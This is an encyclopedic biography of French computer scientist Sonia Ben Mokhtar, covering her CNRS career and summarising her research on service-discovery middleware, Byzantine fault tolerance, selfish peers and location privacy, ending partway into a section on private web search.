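# Sonia Ben Mokhtar: from pervasive-computing middleware to privacy research at CNRS

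## Career, posts and roles in the research community

Sonia Ben Mokhtar is a French computer scientist who studies distributed systems and how to keep them reliable and private when some participants fail, cheat or spy. She is a research director at CNRS (Centre national de la recherche scientifique), France's main public research organisation. She works at LIRIS, a computer science laboratory in Lyon that CNRS runs jointly with the engineering school INSA Lyon and other local institutions. She has headed the LIRIS team DRIM since 2017 and is one of the three directors of PEPR Cybersecurity, a national research programme with a budget of €65 million.

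### Terms of the field

A distributed system is a set of many computers that work together over a network to provide one service. Web search, file sharing between home computers and blockchains all run on such systems. Middleware is the software between the operating system and the applications. It lets programs on different machines, often written by people who have never met, find each other and exchange requests.

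In a large enough group of machines, some will always fail. The mildest failure is a crash, after which the machine stops responding. In the worst case, the machine is a Byzantine participant, which may behave in any way, including maliciously. It can send opposite answers to two neighbours, or follow the rules for a week and then attack. (The name comes from a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.) A designer who allows for Byzantine participants doesn't have to guess what an attacker will do, but the system needs extra machines and extra messages.

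A selfish participant is easier to predict than a saboteur because it breaks the protocol only to save its own resources or gain a benefit, like a file-sharing user who downloads films but switches off uploading. A designer can therefore discourage it by ensuring that it loses more by cheating than it gains, though this would not stop a saboteur.

Spying is a separate problem, because a machine can follow every rule of a protocol and still learn a lot from the data passing through it, such as where somebody sleeps or what they look up at night. One hardware defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that runs code and holds data which the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone are the most important in her work. With a TEE, a search query can pass through a stranger's computer without the stranger being able to read it, as long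 as the processor's protection holds.

In federated learning, devices train a shared machine-learning model by sending model updates, not their data, to a central server. In decentralised learning, devices exchange models directly with one another, without a central server. The raw data stay on the devices in both, but a Byzantine device can still send a harmful update, and whoever receives an honest update can still try to work out the data used to produce it.

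### From Paris to Lyon

Sonia Ben Mokhtar received her doctorate in 2007 from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris, according to her own short biography, *Sonia Ben Mokhtar*. Valérie Issarny and Nikolaos Georgantas supervised her thesis on middleware in ARLES, a team at INRIA, the French national institute for research in computer science. MiMove has since succeeded ARLES. She then spent two years as a research associate at University College London, working with Licia Capra, and joined CNRS as a researcher at LIRIS in October 2009.

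LIRIS's activity report on the DRIM team, *Rapport d'activité 2009-2014*, also dates her recruitment to 2009. It gives her grade as *chargée de recherche*, the lower of the two permanent grades for CNRS researchers, who do research full time, whereas professors and associate professors also have to teach. In 2014 she was the only permanent CNRS researcher in DRIM, alongside three professors and five associate professors. She worked in two of the team's three areas, robust data management in distributed and mobile systems, and trust and privacy. She also continued to work with Capra's group in London after the move, and LIRIS lists joint work from 2009 and 2012 on passing messages through networks of phones with only intermittent contact.

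In 2017 she obtained her habilitation, a French qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to supervise doctoral students independently. Her LIRIS publication record lists its title as "Contributions To Building Reliable Distributed Systems".

Neither her biography nor her LIRIS record gives the year she was promoted to research director, the senior CNRS grade. She still held the junior grade in 2014, and by March 2024 CNRS was calling her *directrice de recherche* in a booklet on its cybersecurity work. Candidates for the senior grade usually hold a habilitation, so a date after 2017 is the better guess.

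### The DRIM team

DRIM (distributed systems, information retrieval and mobility) is one of a dozen teams at LIRIS. In 2014 its head was Lionel Brunie, a professor at INSA Lyon, and its deputy head was Sylvie Calabretto. Much of the team's activity then centered on a doctoral college with the universities of Passau and Milan, in which students prepared joint doctorates and the partners held a workshop every six months. The college began in 2008 with one joint doctoral student. By 2014, according to LIRIS, it had 15 permanent researchers and nearly 20 doctoral students. The college's heads in Passau and Milan, Harald Kosch and Ernesto Damiani, both published with Ben Mokhtar in the following years.

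Ben Mokhtar took over the team in 2017. Brunie is still a member, and Elod Egyed-Zsigmond is now her deputy, according to LIRIS's *Team DRIM*. The team had eleven permanent members by 2025. It covers three areas:

- semantic information retrieval and document engineering
- trust, reputation and privacy in distributed systems
- robust middleware for distributed and mobile systems

Only the last two of these are her own field. In 2026 members of DRIM also published on sexism in internet memes and on apprentices who drop out of their courses. She had no part in that work, so the team's output is a poor measure of hers. LIRIS lists 641 publications for the team and 81 for her. Her list includes software deposits and unpublished manuscripts, sometimes for a paper that is already on it. It has no entries for 2023 and omits a 2025 conference paper on recommender systems that carries her name and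 appears in the team's list.

Besides running the team, she heads the laboratory's international relations.

### Societies and conference committees

Her longest service to a learned society was in the French chapter of SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), where she was vice-chair from 2012 to 2018 and chair from 2018 to 2020. From 2016 to 2020 she also helped to organise a yearly winter school on distributed systems and networks, which the chapter held with a CNRS research network, the GDR Réseaux et Systèmes Distribués. A GDR (*groupement de recherche*) brings together people from many laboratories who work on one subject. She has since become a co-chair of this GDR.

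The rest of her service has been to conferences, which matter more in computer science than in most other disciplines because researchers publish much of their best work there. Each conference has a programme committee that chooses the papers. UCAR's *ACM Symposium on High-Performance Parallel and Distributed Computing*, a page on one such conference, describes its committee's task as reviewing all the papers and holding the presentation sessions. In practice, several members read each submission, write reports on it and argue over the doubtful cases, and they usually reject most submissions. The programme chairs recruit the members and settle disagreements. Ben Mokhtar was publicity chair for EuroSys in 2022, a role that involves promoting the event but gives no say over the papers.

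She has sat on at least these programme committees:

| Conference | Subject | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware | Middleware and distributed platforms | 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 |
| DSN | Dependable systems and networks | 2017, 2018, 2021 |
| ICDCS | Distributed computing systems | 2016, 2017, 2018 |
| SRDS | Reliable distributed systems | 2016, 2017, 2022 |
| EuroSys | Computer systems in general | 2018, 2019, 2020 |
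| PETS | Privacy-enhancing technologies | 2020, 2021, 2022 |
| The Web Conference | The web | 2020 |

The privacy symposium PETS enters the list only in 2020, several years after her first papers on private search and location data.

A seat on one of these committees means that the chairs trusted her to judge other people's work. Such seats are not rare, as the 2023 Middleware committee had sixty members under two chairs. Some members had worked with her, including her former supervisor Issarny and several co-authors.

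Programme chairs have more influence, but the record of Ben Mokhtar's work in that role is less clear. In its review of the year, *Faits marquants 2025*, LIRIS announced five appointments for two members of DRIM, Ben Mokhtar and the INSA Lyon professor Sara Bouchenak. Two were programme chairs for 2026, one at Middleware and one at EDCC, the European Dependable Computing Conference. The committee page of Middleware 2026 confirms that Bouchenak holds the Middleware post. The EDCC post may well be Ben Mokhtar's. Either of them could also hold the other three, which are chair of the jury for the Lovelace-Babbage prize, a place on the steering committee of DSN and the organisation of that conference's tutorials in 2026.

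### PEPR Cybersecurity

A PEPR (*programme et équipements prioritaires de recherche*) is a large research programme that the French state funds in a field it considers a priority. The cybersecurity PEPR stems from a national strategy that the President announced in February 2021. The strategy had a budget of €1 billion, including €720 million of public money, according to IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes. The PEPR's €65 million is about nine per cent of the public share. The rest of the strategy is closer to the market and aims to triple the French cybersecurity industry's turnover by 2025.

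The state launched the programme on 21 June 2022 and put CNRS, Inria (formerly written INRIA) and CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission, jointly in charge. Its purpose is basic research that industry and the state can later use. According to the press release *Stratégie nationale « Cybersécurité » de France 2030* (2023), it covers ten research challenges and involves about 200 permanent researchers from the three organisations and from 23 universities and *grandes écoles*. Most of the money goes to projects. The directors choose some subjects in advance and form a team around each, and for others they hold an open competition, which the national research funding agency runs.

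Seven projects of the first sort started in 2022. One of them, iPoP, covers personal data protection and is the closest to Ben Mokhtar's own research. Another, SecureCompute, develops cryptography for data that people store and process on machines they do not control. The other five cover security protocols, malware, attack detection, the search for vulnerabilities and secure hardware. The first open competition added two more projects in April 2023, which share €10 million. One studies attacks on devices such as smartphones, and the other tests the strength of current cryptography.

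Ben Mokhtar directs the programme for CNRS, alongside Ludovic Mé for Inria and Géraud Canet for CEA. Her predecessor at CNRS was Gildas Avoine, a professor at INSA Rennes. According to IRISA, he still held the post in mid-2022, when the directors presented the first seven projects. CNRS named Ben Mokhtar as director by March 2024, so the handover took place between those dates. She inherited a programme whose first projects were already fixed, and its original design was not her work.

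CNRS has also given two lengths for the programme. *Presentation of the national Cyber-strategy*, which announced the first projects, and the booklet of March 2024 both give six years. *Renforcer la cybersécurité pour permettre la souveraineté numérique*, an information sheet of August 2026, gives eight, from 2022 to 2029. The budget is €65 million in each case, which averages about €8 million a year over eight years, compared with almost €11 million over six.

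Part of the job is public representation. In February 2026, several national programmes on digital subjects held a joint meeting. Inria's *Programme Lundi 2 février* lists Ben Mokhtar as a speaker at the opening session, alongside the minister for artificial intelligence and digital affairs. The next morning she was to introduce a lecture by Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto on whether people can trust AI algorithms. She was also scheduled for a workshop on resilient and confidential distributed AI, where she would represent REDEEM, a research project in the separate national programme on AI.

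### The joint laboratory with iExec

Ben Mokhtar also belongs to RedChainLab, a joint laboratory with the company iExec, which runs a blockchain-based marketplace for computing power. CNRS describes its joint laboratories with companies as partnerships in which both sides share the governance and the research programme over the medium to long term, which makes them a closer tie than an ordinary contract. The laboratory's own page on her, *Dr. Sonia Ben Mokhtar (HdR)*, gives only her posts and her field. (HdR is the French abbreviation for the habilitation.)

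Some of her recent subjects are clearly related to the company's business. One 2025 paper is about how a marketplace for computing can reward reliable work when nobody can observe how each machine behaves. Others are about trusted execution environments on machines whose owners may be dishonest, a risk for anyone who rents a stranger's computer.

### The Order of Merit

LIRIS lists her appointment as a knight of the *Ordre national du Mérite* among the honours of 2025. This state order rewards distinguished service, and knight is its first rank. She received the insignia in the lecture hall of the CNRS regional office, with Antoine Petit, the chief executive of CNRS, present. In *Nomination of Sonia Ben Mokhtar as Knight of the French National Order*, LIRIS reported that the ceremony had taken place the previous week but gave no date. It must have taken place before Thierry Dauxois succeeded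 Petit on 10 June 2026 (CNRS, 2026).

In the same notice, LIRIS called her "a leading scientific figure" and praised her drive for excellence, but such praise from her own laboratory proves very little. Institutional pages like this one, and her own biography, are good evidence for posts and dates, because an employer knows whom it employs and the two sources agree wherever they overlap. They are no evidence that the systems she designed work or that the attacks she described succeed. The notice's list of reasons for the honour is more useful, because it gives as much space to the team, the national programme and the conference committees as to her research.

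### Collaborators

Ben Mokhtar rarely publishes alone. Her habilitation is the only work since 2013 that LIRIS lists under her name alone. Her group of co-authors has changed about every four years, usually along with her research subject.

Brunie was Ben Mokhtar's most frequent co-author from 2013 to 2016, appearing on more than half of her listed publications. Several of the team's doctoral students published with them, including Vincent Primault, who worked on location privacy, and Albin Petit, who worked on private web search. A second line of work, on Byzantine and selfish participants, was with Vivien Quéma in Grenoble and also involved Pierre-Louis Aublin and Jérémie Decouchant.

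From 2017 to 2019, Bouchenak replaced Brunie as a frequent co-author, co-writing twelve of Ben Mokhtar's twenty papers, and Antoine Boutet co-wrote eight. Most of this work concerns traces of people's movements, and Mohamed Maouche and Sophie Cerf led much of it. In the same years, Ben Mokhtar began to publish on trusted hardware with Pascal Felber and Valerio Schiavoni of the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland.

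No single co-author dominates Ben Mokhtar's publications from 2020 to 2022. Etienne Rivière and Vlad Nitu, a CNRS colleague in DRIM, each co-wrote four of them. She worked with Rivière on delays in large data stores and on private recommendation services, and with Nitu on federated learning and on learning without a server.

Since 2024 Ben Mokhtar has published mainly with two groups. Her usual co-authors on trusted hardware and computing marketplaces are Anthony Simonet-Boulogne and Matthieu Bettinger. She has also resumed working with Maouche, now joined by César Sabater, Ousmane Touat and Julien Nicolas, on decentralised learning and recommendation. The first author of most of these papers is a younger colleague, often a doctoral student. In this field the first author has normally done most of the building and measuring, so her own contribution is more often choosing the problem and supervising,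 though its size cannot be determined from an author list.

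## Middleware research in Paris and London

Ben Mokhtar's first research problem was how devices brought together by chance can use each other. It comes from pervasive computing, a vision Mark Weiser introduced in the early 1990s of small, cheap, networked computers throughout everyday surroundings. For example, a traveller with a handheld computer might enter a waiting room and want to watch a film from the room's server on its large screen. The three devices come from different makers, who never planned for them to work together.

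Programs on such a network offer their functions as services. Each service publishes a description, which a discovery protocol compares with other programs' requests. Classic protocols compared the wording, so a request for "showVideo" would miss a screen whose maker had called the same function "renderMovie" (both names are illustrative). In an article on the ARLES team's work, Issarny, Georgantas and Ben Mokhtar described this diversity as the obstacle to combining devices on the spot. The American projects Gaia and Aura avoided it by putting the same platform on every device. *COCOA* (Ben Mokhtar, Georgantas and Issarny, 2007) argues that this excludes every device without the platform.

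Her doctoral thesis, *Semantic Middleware for Service-Oriented Pervasive Computing*, instead has devices compare meanings. It presents a model of services with rules for matching them, a registry that applies the rules quickly, and a method for combining services within quality limits. All three rely on ontologies, shared vocabularies that arrange concepts from general to specific. Software called a reasoner uses the definitions to work out which concepts include which others.

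Manufacturers can name their functions as they like, but they still have to agree to describe them with the same ontology, because the rules only compare concepts within one ontology. Whether competing manufacturers would do that is a commercial question that researchers could not answer with a laboratory prototype.

### When an offer satisfies a request

*EASY* (Ben Mokhtar, Preuveneers and colleagues, 2007), printed in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2008, describes the model and the registry in detail. The basic unit is a capability, which is one function that a service offers or a client requests. It has inputs, outputs, a category and a set of properties. Some properties are concepts, such as the type of network, and others are numbers, such as price or latency (the delay before an answer).

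The rules compare an offered concept with a requested one and give one of four results, which the team adapted from earlier work by Paolucci and colleagues:

| Result | The offered concept is |
|---|---|
| Exact | the same as the requested one |
| Plug-in | more general |
| Subsumes | more specific |
| Fail | unrelated |

An exact match between two capabilities requires "exact" for the inputs, the outputs and the category. An inclusive match also allows "plug-in", and a weak match allows anything except "fail". In the team's example of how a weak match can go wrong, a service that translates only between Latin languages is matched with a client that offers text in any language, and the service breaks down when the text is Greek.

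The team accepted offers that were more general than the request. They took an offer in a general category as a promise to do everything in the categories below it, so their "digital server" can act as a game, music or video server. An ontology doesn't guarantee this, because all video servers can be digital servers even if some digital servers hold only music. The rule is therefore safe only if all makers read the categories as the team did.

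If several offers match, the registry counts the levels in the ontology between each offered concept and the requested one. It multiplies each count by a weight, which is at least as high for the riskier subsumes matches as for plug-in matches, and ranks the offer with the lowest total first. The offer must also meet every required property. If there is still a tie, the registry adds up scores for the properties, using weights the user can set.

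In the article's example of the tie-break, a traveller at a station can choose between the station's video server, which is fast but costs money, and another passenger's music collection, which is free but unreliable. With equal weights on price, latency, availability and network, the server wins by 2.36 to 1.64. The free collection wins only if price weighs more than the other three together. The scoring is cruder than it looks because it scales each property by its spread among the candidates. With only two candidates, the better value always gets about 0.68 and the worse about 0.32, so a price gap of one cent counts as much as a gap of ten euros.

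### Making the matching fast

Reasoning over an ontology was too slow for someone standing in a waiting room. Ben Mokhtar, Anupam Kaul, Georgantas and Issarny analysed this delay in *Efficient Semantic Service Discovery in Pervasive Computing Environments*, a 2006 Middleware conference paper, and reported a discovery method that responded faster than protocols that matched services by wording. The EASY article extends that work.

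In the EASY tests, matching one request with one offer took four to five seconds on a notebook with a 1.6 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. The request had seven inputs and three outputs, and the ontology was a teaching example about pizza with 99 classes. The team got similar times with three different reasoners. Loading the ontology and working out its hierarchy took 76 to 78 per cent of the total, but a system needs to do that only once. It must repeat most of the remaining work, which took about a second, for every offer, so a registry with 100 services would need close to two minutes to answer one request.

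The team solved this by running the reasoner in advance and storing its conclusions as numbers. Davy Preuveneers and Yolande Berbers of the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, two of the co-authors, had described the coding in a 2006 technical report. Each concept gets its own prime number, and its code is that prime multiplied by the primes of all its ancestors. A concept whose prime is 11 and whose ancestors have the primes 2 and 7 gets the code 2 × 7 × 11 = 154. To check whether one concept includes another, a device tests whether the first concept's prime divides the second's code.

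The main advantage is that an ontology can grow without invalidating existing codes, including those already stored on devices, because each new concept takes the next unused prime. The drawback is longer codes. Ben Mokhtar and colleagues called their code lengths "comparable if not better" than those of existing methods, but on all six hierarchies they tested, their longest code was longer than that of a method by Krall and colleagues. On the largest hierarchy, it was 681 bits against 350. Only their average lengths look better, and they compared these with the other methods' maximums.

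For example, a phone might request a video display when a television offers a more general media service.

| Concept | Parent | Own prime | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaRenderer | none | 2 | 2 |
| VideoDisplay | MediaRenderer | 3 | 6 |
| AudioPlayer | MediaRenderer | 5 | 10 |
| MediaStream | none | 7 | 7 |
| VideoStream | MediaStream | 11 | 77 |

The phone requests the category VideoDisplay, supplies a VideoStream and requires a latency below 10 milliseconds. The television advertises itself as a MediaRenderer that takes a MediaStream, with a latency of 6 milliseconds. Because 2 divides 6, the television's category is more general than the one requested, and because 7 divides 77, the same is true of the input. Both results are plug-in, which makes this an inclusive match, and the latency is within the limit, so the television qualifies. Its score is twice the plug-in weight, because each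 of the two concepts is one level away. A projector that advertised exactly VideoDisplay and VideoStream would score zero and rank first. A loudspeaker listed as an AudioPlayer doesn't match, because 5 doesn't divide 6 and 3 doesn't divide 10.

The registry also reduces the number of comparisons. It arranges capabilities in graphs, with the most general at the top, and records which ontologies each graph uses. When a request arrives, the registry skips graphs that use other ontologies and compares the request with the top capability in each remaining graph. If that capability does not match, it skips everything below it.

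This shortcut is safe for exact and inclusive matches, because if something lower in the graph were general enough for the request, the top would be too. The article's proof assumes the same logic for weak matches, but that logic can fail when a concept has two parents. Suppose a smart television counts as both a video display and an internet terminal, and its graph has a general video display at the top. A request for an internet terminal fails at the top, so the registry never reaches the smart television, although it would weakly match the request.

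To test the design, the team added EASY to Ariadne, an existing discovery protocol for mobile devices that form a network without fixed equipment. Ariadne can run without a central registry. A device that detects no registry for a while starts an election among nearby devices, which accept or refuse the role depending partly on their remaining resources. The elected registries exchange short summaries of the ontologies they cover, so each can forward requests it can't answer. A summary may wrongly indicate that a registry has the right service, but it never wrongly rules one out.

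The team ran the tests with 1 to 100 services and 22 ontologies on a notebook with the same speed and memory as before, and averaged five runs. Matching a request took a few milliseconds, and barely slowed as services were added. Without the graphs it took about 50 per cent longer, so the codes account for most of the drop from seconds to milliseconds. These times exclude reading the text of the request.

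EASY was also faster than Ariadne's original matching by wording, which slowed with every added service. Part of that advantage comes from reading each description only once, when the service registers, which a registry based on wording could presumably do too. The tests show that matching by meaning needn't be slow on a 2007 laptop, but they give little evidence of how it would perform on the much weaker handhelds of the time. The team also didn't measure how often users would have wanted the services that the registry picked.

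### Combining services within quality limits

COCOA is the team's system for combining services in the right order, such as those needed to show a film on someone else's screen. In its main scenario, a traveller called Jerry waits in Paris for a train to London and opens a film application on his handheld. The application has to browse a catalogue, look for a display, fetch the stream and keep checking who is in the room. If somebody comes in, it moves the film to Jerry's handheld.

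The task and the services each prescribe an order of steps. COCOA turns each order into a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. It links the automata of all suitable services and follows the task through them, looking at each step for a service that can perform it. It can leave one service halfway and come back, for example to browse films on the film server, find a screen elsewhere and then stream from the server. It rejects any plan that leaves a service unfinished. A task can also require the same service for two steps, such as booking a hotel room and paying for it.

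COCOA is stricter than EASY about matches because nobody checks the plan before it runs. It rejects weak matches and requires the client to supply every input that a service needs. The rule in the EASY article requires only that the service can use each input the client supplies, so a service that also needs a card number could match a phone that cannot supply one.

Quality limits can apply to a single step or to the whole plan. For steps in sequence, latencies and costs add up and availabilities multiply, so two services that each work 90 per cent of the time, for example, give a plan that works 81 per cent of the time. If a step repeats with probability *p*, its expected latency is the latency of one run divided by 1 − *p*. For users who want a guarantee, COCOA calculates a worst case instead. It first gives every step a perfect value, then replaces that value with the real one when it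 chooses a service. The total can only get worse as this happens, so COCOA drops a plan as soon as it breaks a limit.

Ben Mokhtar and colleagues tested the combining step on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz processor. For a task with 20 steps and services with 30 capabilities, COCOA took 32 milliseconds to find the two workable plans among 36 partial ones. Reading the descriptions took 152 milliseconds. Quality limits made the search faster because they eliminated plans early. The test ended once COCOA had a plan, so it did not cover what happens when a screen disappears in the middle of the film.

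She later returned to service discovery at LIRIS. *Interoperable Semantic and Syntactic Service Discovery for Ambient Computing Environments*, written with Raverdy and other colleagues, again dealt with devices whose makers had worked independently. In London, though, she mainly studied the people carrying the devices.

### Passing content between phones

The title of Ben Mokhtar and Capra's (2009) conference paper, *From pervasive to social computing*, describes the change well. With Afra Mashhadi, they worked on delay-tolerant networks, in which there may never be a complete connection between sender and receiver. A phone stores a message until it comes close to another phone, then passes it on. Students could spread news of a campus event this way without a mobile operator.

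The difficulty is choosing which phones should carry a message. If every phone copies every message to every phone it meets, messages spread quickly, but batteries run down and people receive a lot they don't want. *Habit* (Mashhadi, Ben Mokhtar and Capra, 2009) combines two kinds of information to avoid this. Each phone keeps track of which others it meets regularly. When phones meet, they also exchange data about the "network of interest", which records whose content each user wants. A phone then uses both to work out the path a message should take.

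Habit is designed for high precision, so that phones receive only content their owners want, and high recall, so that everyone who wants an item gets it. For example, if ten people want an item and it reaches eight of them and two others, precision and recall are both 80 per cent. If Habit relied only on regular meetings, it would favour a commuter who sees hundreds of people, even if none of them wanted the message.

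Like most designs of the time, this one assumes that phone owners are willing to carry other people's messages. In *Fair content dissemination in participatory DTNs* (delay-tolerant networks), Mashhadi, Ben Mokhtar and Capra (2012) examined what happens without that assumption. They found that leading protocols spread the work very unevenly by repeatedly choosing the same well-connected phones. The owners of those phones have the most reason to stop taking part, and delivery suffers when they do.

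They had each phone estimate how busy different parts of the network are and send messages through the least busy part. They added this to a protocol in which the sender plans the route, and simulated it on several real mobility traces. Delivery stayed high and the load was shared more fairly. Mashhadi continued to work on the problem in a doctoral thesis at University College London, *Content dissemination in participatory delay tolerant networks* (2011).

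A mobility trace is a record of where people went or whom they met. For *Reality Mining*, for example, Eagle and Pentland (2005) collected data from one hundred mobile phones over six months and used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to study their owners' social patterns. Replaying a trace lets researchers test rival protocols on exactly the same meetings, with the routines and long gaps of real life, which randomly generated movements tend to lack. This gives good evidence that one protocol distributes work better than another, but much weaker evidence about willingness, the main subject of the 2012 paper. The people in a trace never had to decide whether to use their battery on a stranger's video, so the simulation has to assume when they would refuse. Habit also needs to know what content each person would have wanted, which a record of meetings doesn't reveal.

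Two features of this early work return in Lyon, though this connection is inferred from the papers, not taken from her own account. The first is the lack of a central operator, both in the elected registries of Paris and in the phones of London. The second is dependence on strangers' machines, which she trusted steadily less. EASY assumes that a service describes itself accurately. By 2012 her work allows for phones that refuse to help, and deals with this by asking less of them. Her later work on selfish participants also allows for cheating. Habit creates a privacy problem of the kind she later studied, because it has phones record whom their owners meet and pass on their owners' interests.

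## Fault tolerance, location privacy and private web search in Lyon

In her London work, Ben Mokhtar assumed that phones might not cooperate but would not send false information. She dropped the second assumption in Lyon, where her first projects dealt with Byzantine and selfish participants. These were also the subject of her habilitation, which Ben Mokhtar (2017) summarised in *HDR de Sonia Ben Mokhtar*.

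### Agreement with a dishonest leader

An organisation can keep a service available when a server fails by running the same program on several servers. If every server starts in the same state and carries out the same requests in the same order, they all give the same answers, and a client can ignore a server whose answer differs from the rest. It is hard to settle the order when some servers are Byzantine. To tolerate *f* of them, a protocol needs at least 3*f* + 1 servers, so four servers can tolerate one.

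Most later designs build on PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance), which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. One server, the leader, gives each request a number. The servers then exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they all have the same number for that request. If the leader stops working, the other servers replace it after a timer runs out.

A leader that works slowly is harder to deal with. It can delay each request for almost as long as the timer allows, so the other servers have no grounds for replacing it. The answers stay correct but arrive too slowly to be useful. In the abstract of a talk, *Robust Byzantine Fault Tolerant State Machine Replication Protocols*, Ben Mokhtar called such a leader "smartly" malicious.

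The slides for the talk, Ben Mokhtar's *Robust BFT Protocols* (2013), include figures for how four protocols coped with an attack:

| Protocol | Peak requests per second | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 |
| HQ | 7,629 | no figure |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 |

These numbers come from a 2009 paper on a rival protocol, Aardvark, and the attacker in that test was a faulty client. They show how fragile the fast protocols were, but not how much damage a slow leader can do.

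Three protocols already limited that damage, but Ben Mokhtar pointed out a weakness in each. Aardvark sets a rising target for its leader and replaces any leader that falls behind. This works only under a constant load, because a leader that takes over in a quiet period gets a low target and can stay slow when demand picks up. Prime has the leader send fixed-size messages at regular intervals so that delays stand out, but this requires a network whose own delays vary little. Spinning changes the leader after a fixed number of requests, but a malicious leader can still stall for nearly a full timeout on each turn.

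In *RBFT*, Aublin, Ben Mokhtar and Quema (2013) presented Redundant Byzantine Fault Tolerance. It runs *f* + 1 copies of the agreement protocol at once, each with its leader on a different machine, and compares their speeds instead of estimating how fast a leader ought to be. Every copy orders all the requests, but the machines execute them only in the order chosen by one copy, the master, while the others serve as backups.

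To tolerate one fault, RBFT needs four machines and two copies. Say machine A leads the master and machine B leads the backup. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the request to all four machines.
2. The machines forward it to each other. Once a machine has it from two machines, it hands the request to both copies.
3. In each copy, the leader proposes a number and the machines exchange their two rounds of messages. The number is final once three machines have committed to it.
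4. The machines carry out the request in the master's order and reply. The client accepts an answer when two machines agree on it.

Two surveys give different thresholds for the second step. *SoK* (2021), which covers agreement protocols for blockchains, puts it at three machines, while *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) puts it at two. Two is enough, because at least one of any two machines is honest and will have forwarded the request to everyone.

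Meanwhile, each machine measures how many requests each copy is ordering. Suppose A is malicious and the master orders 700 requests a second while the backup, under an honest B, orders 1,000. If that gap is larger than the protocol permits, the three honest machines vote for a change, which is enough to give both copies new leaders. If B is malicious instead, it can slow the backup so that the master seems fast by comparison, but this does no harm because A is honest. A malicious master leader can therefore slow the service by no more than the permitted gap. The machines also track the delay for each client, which stops a leader from holding back one client's requests while keeping its total rate high.

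In experiments, Aublin and colleagues found that RBFT was about as fast as the most robust earlier protocols without faults. Under attack, it lost at most about 3 per cent of its performance, while existing protocols lost at least 78 per cent in their worst cases.

RBFT sends many extra messages. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* gives the total for each request as 2(*n*³ + *n*² + *n*) with *n* machines, or 168 for four machines, but this formula assumes one copy per machine. With the two copies RBFT runs on four machines, the same way of counting gives 96, compared with 44 for a single copy without the forwarding step. Seven machines, which can tolerate two faults, would need 378. According to the survey, RBFT may also change leaders needlessly when the machines are far apart, because an honest leader can look unfair to clients with slow connections to it.

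In an independent test reported in *BFT-Bench* (2016), Gupta, Perronne and Bouchenak ran the original RBFT code on four machines of a French research cluster and crashed the leader after five minutes. PBFT slowed sharply and recovered, but RBFT stopped responding. Its clients kept trying to send requests to the crashed machine because the prototype's client code could not handle a server crash. The flaw was in the code rather than the protocol, but it made RBFT fail on a crash, the mildest fault it was designed to survive. When a machine flooded the others with junk messages, RBFT lost up to 5 per cent of its performance. The test load was light, with 5 or 10 clients and about 30 milliseconds of simulated computing per request, so it gives little idea of how RBFT would behave in a busy system.

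Engineers at the company Evernym built Plenum, an implementation of RBFT, and Hyperledger Indy's *Overview of the system* describes how a digital identity ledger uses it to order transactions. The engineers changed parts of the design so that the machines agree on batches of requests, which reduces the number of messages per request, and replace a leader that crashes as well as one that slows down. This is good evidence that outsiders found the protocol usable, but not that it has withstood a real attack.

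### Participants that take without giving

Replacing a leader doesn't stop other participants from being selfish. In live streaming between home computers, for example, each machine is supposed to pass on the pieces of video it receives, but a selfish one doesn't.

Ben Mokhtar, Decouchant and Quéma designed AcTinG (2014) to catch such machines. Each machine keeps a log of its exchanges that it can't secretly rewrite, and its partners audit the log at unpredictable times. A machine that has skipped its share or left exchanges out of the log risks being expelled and losing the stream.

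An audit also shows the auditors what somebody has been watching. PAG (2016), which the same three researchers wrote with Albin Petit, addresses this side effect. Other machines monitor a machine by comparing fingerprints of what it received with fingerprints of what it passed on. The fingerprints are coded so that the monitors can compare them without seeing the content. In her 2013 slides, Ben Mokhtar had already listed "systems enforcing accountability" among the areas where her work on faults led to privacy.

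### Re-identifying people from their movements

City planners and researchers want records of how people move, and the usual precaution is to remove names before sharing the records. A routine can still identify a person, because few people live on the same street, work in the same place and swim at the same pool on Tuesdays.

A re-identification attack exploits this. The attacker already has some of the past movements of known people and tries to match a new, nameless trace to one of those people. Ben Mokhtar, Maouche and Bouchenak published such an attack, AP-Attack, in 2017. It divides the map into squares and turns each trace into a heat map of how much of a person's activity falls in each square. It then attributes the nameless trace to the known person with the most similar heat map, so the attacker doesn't have to work out which square is home and which is the office.

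A year later, the same three researchers turned the idea into a defence. HMC (2018), short for heat map confusion, alters a trace before its release so that its heat map looks like someone else's. This makes the data less accurate, and the user has to choose how much accuracy to give up. If someone spends the day in an industrial estate and the borrowed heat map belongs to a person in the centre, some points have to move, and a planner counting commuters will get a slightly wrong answer.

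Some people's habits are so distinctive that no single method hides them. Besma Khalfoun, Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Bouchenak compared them to patients with orphan diseases in *MooD* (2019). MooD tries several existing protections on each person's data and combines them if none works alone. If a trace is still hard to protect, MooD can split it into shorter pieces and protect each one separately. It considers each person's privacy individually, whereas an average over the whole dataset can look good while the same few people remain exposed.

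With both HMC and MooD, a trace counts as protected if known attacks fail on it. This test is practical, but a better attack could appear the next year, as AP-Attack had. Differential privacy, which Ben Mokhtar and Primault examined for location data in 2014, sets a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal, whatever the attacker's method. The strength of that limit depends on its setting, and a strict setting adds a lot of noise. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy*, the 2019 survey she wrote with Primault, Boutet and Brunie, places these methods within the wider field.

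Mobility datasets used in research also typically cover a few hundred people at most. Picking out the right person is easier among a hundred people than among a million, so attackers' success rates on such data don't carry over directly to a phone company's records. EDEN (2021) later extended this work to federated learning.

### Hiding a search among other people's searches

People's search histories are distinctive, as their commutes are. Tor, the best-known anonymity network, hides a query's sender from the search engine by passing the query through several relays. But people keep searching for the same kinds of things, so an engine that has their old queries can often infer who sent a new one.

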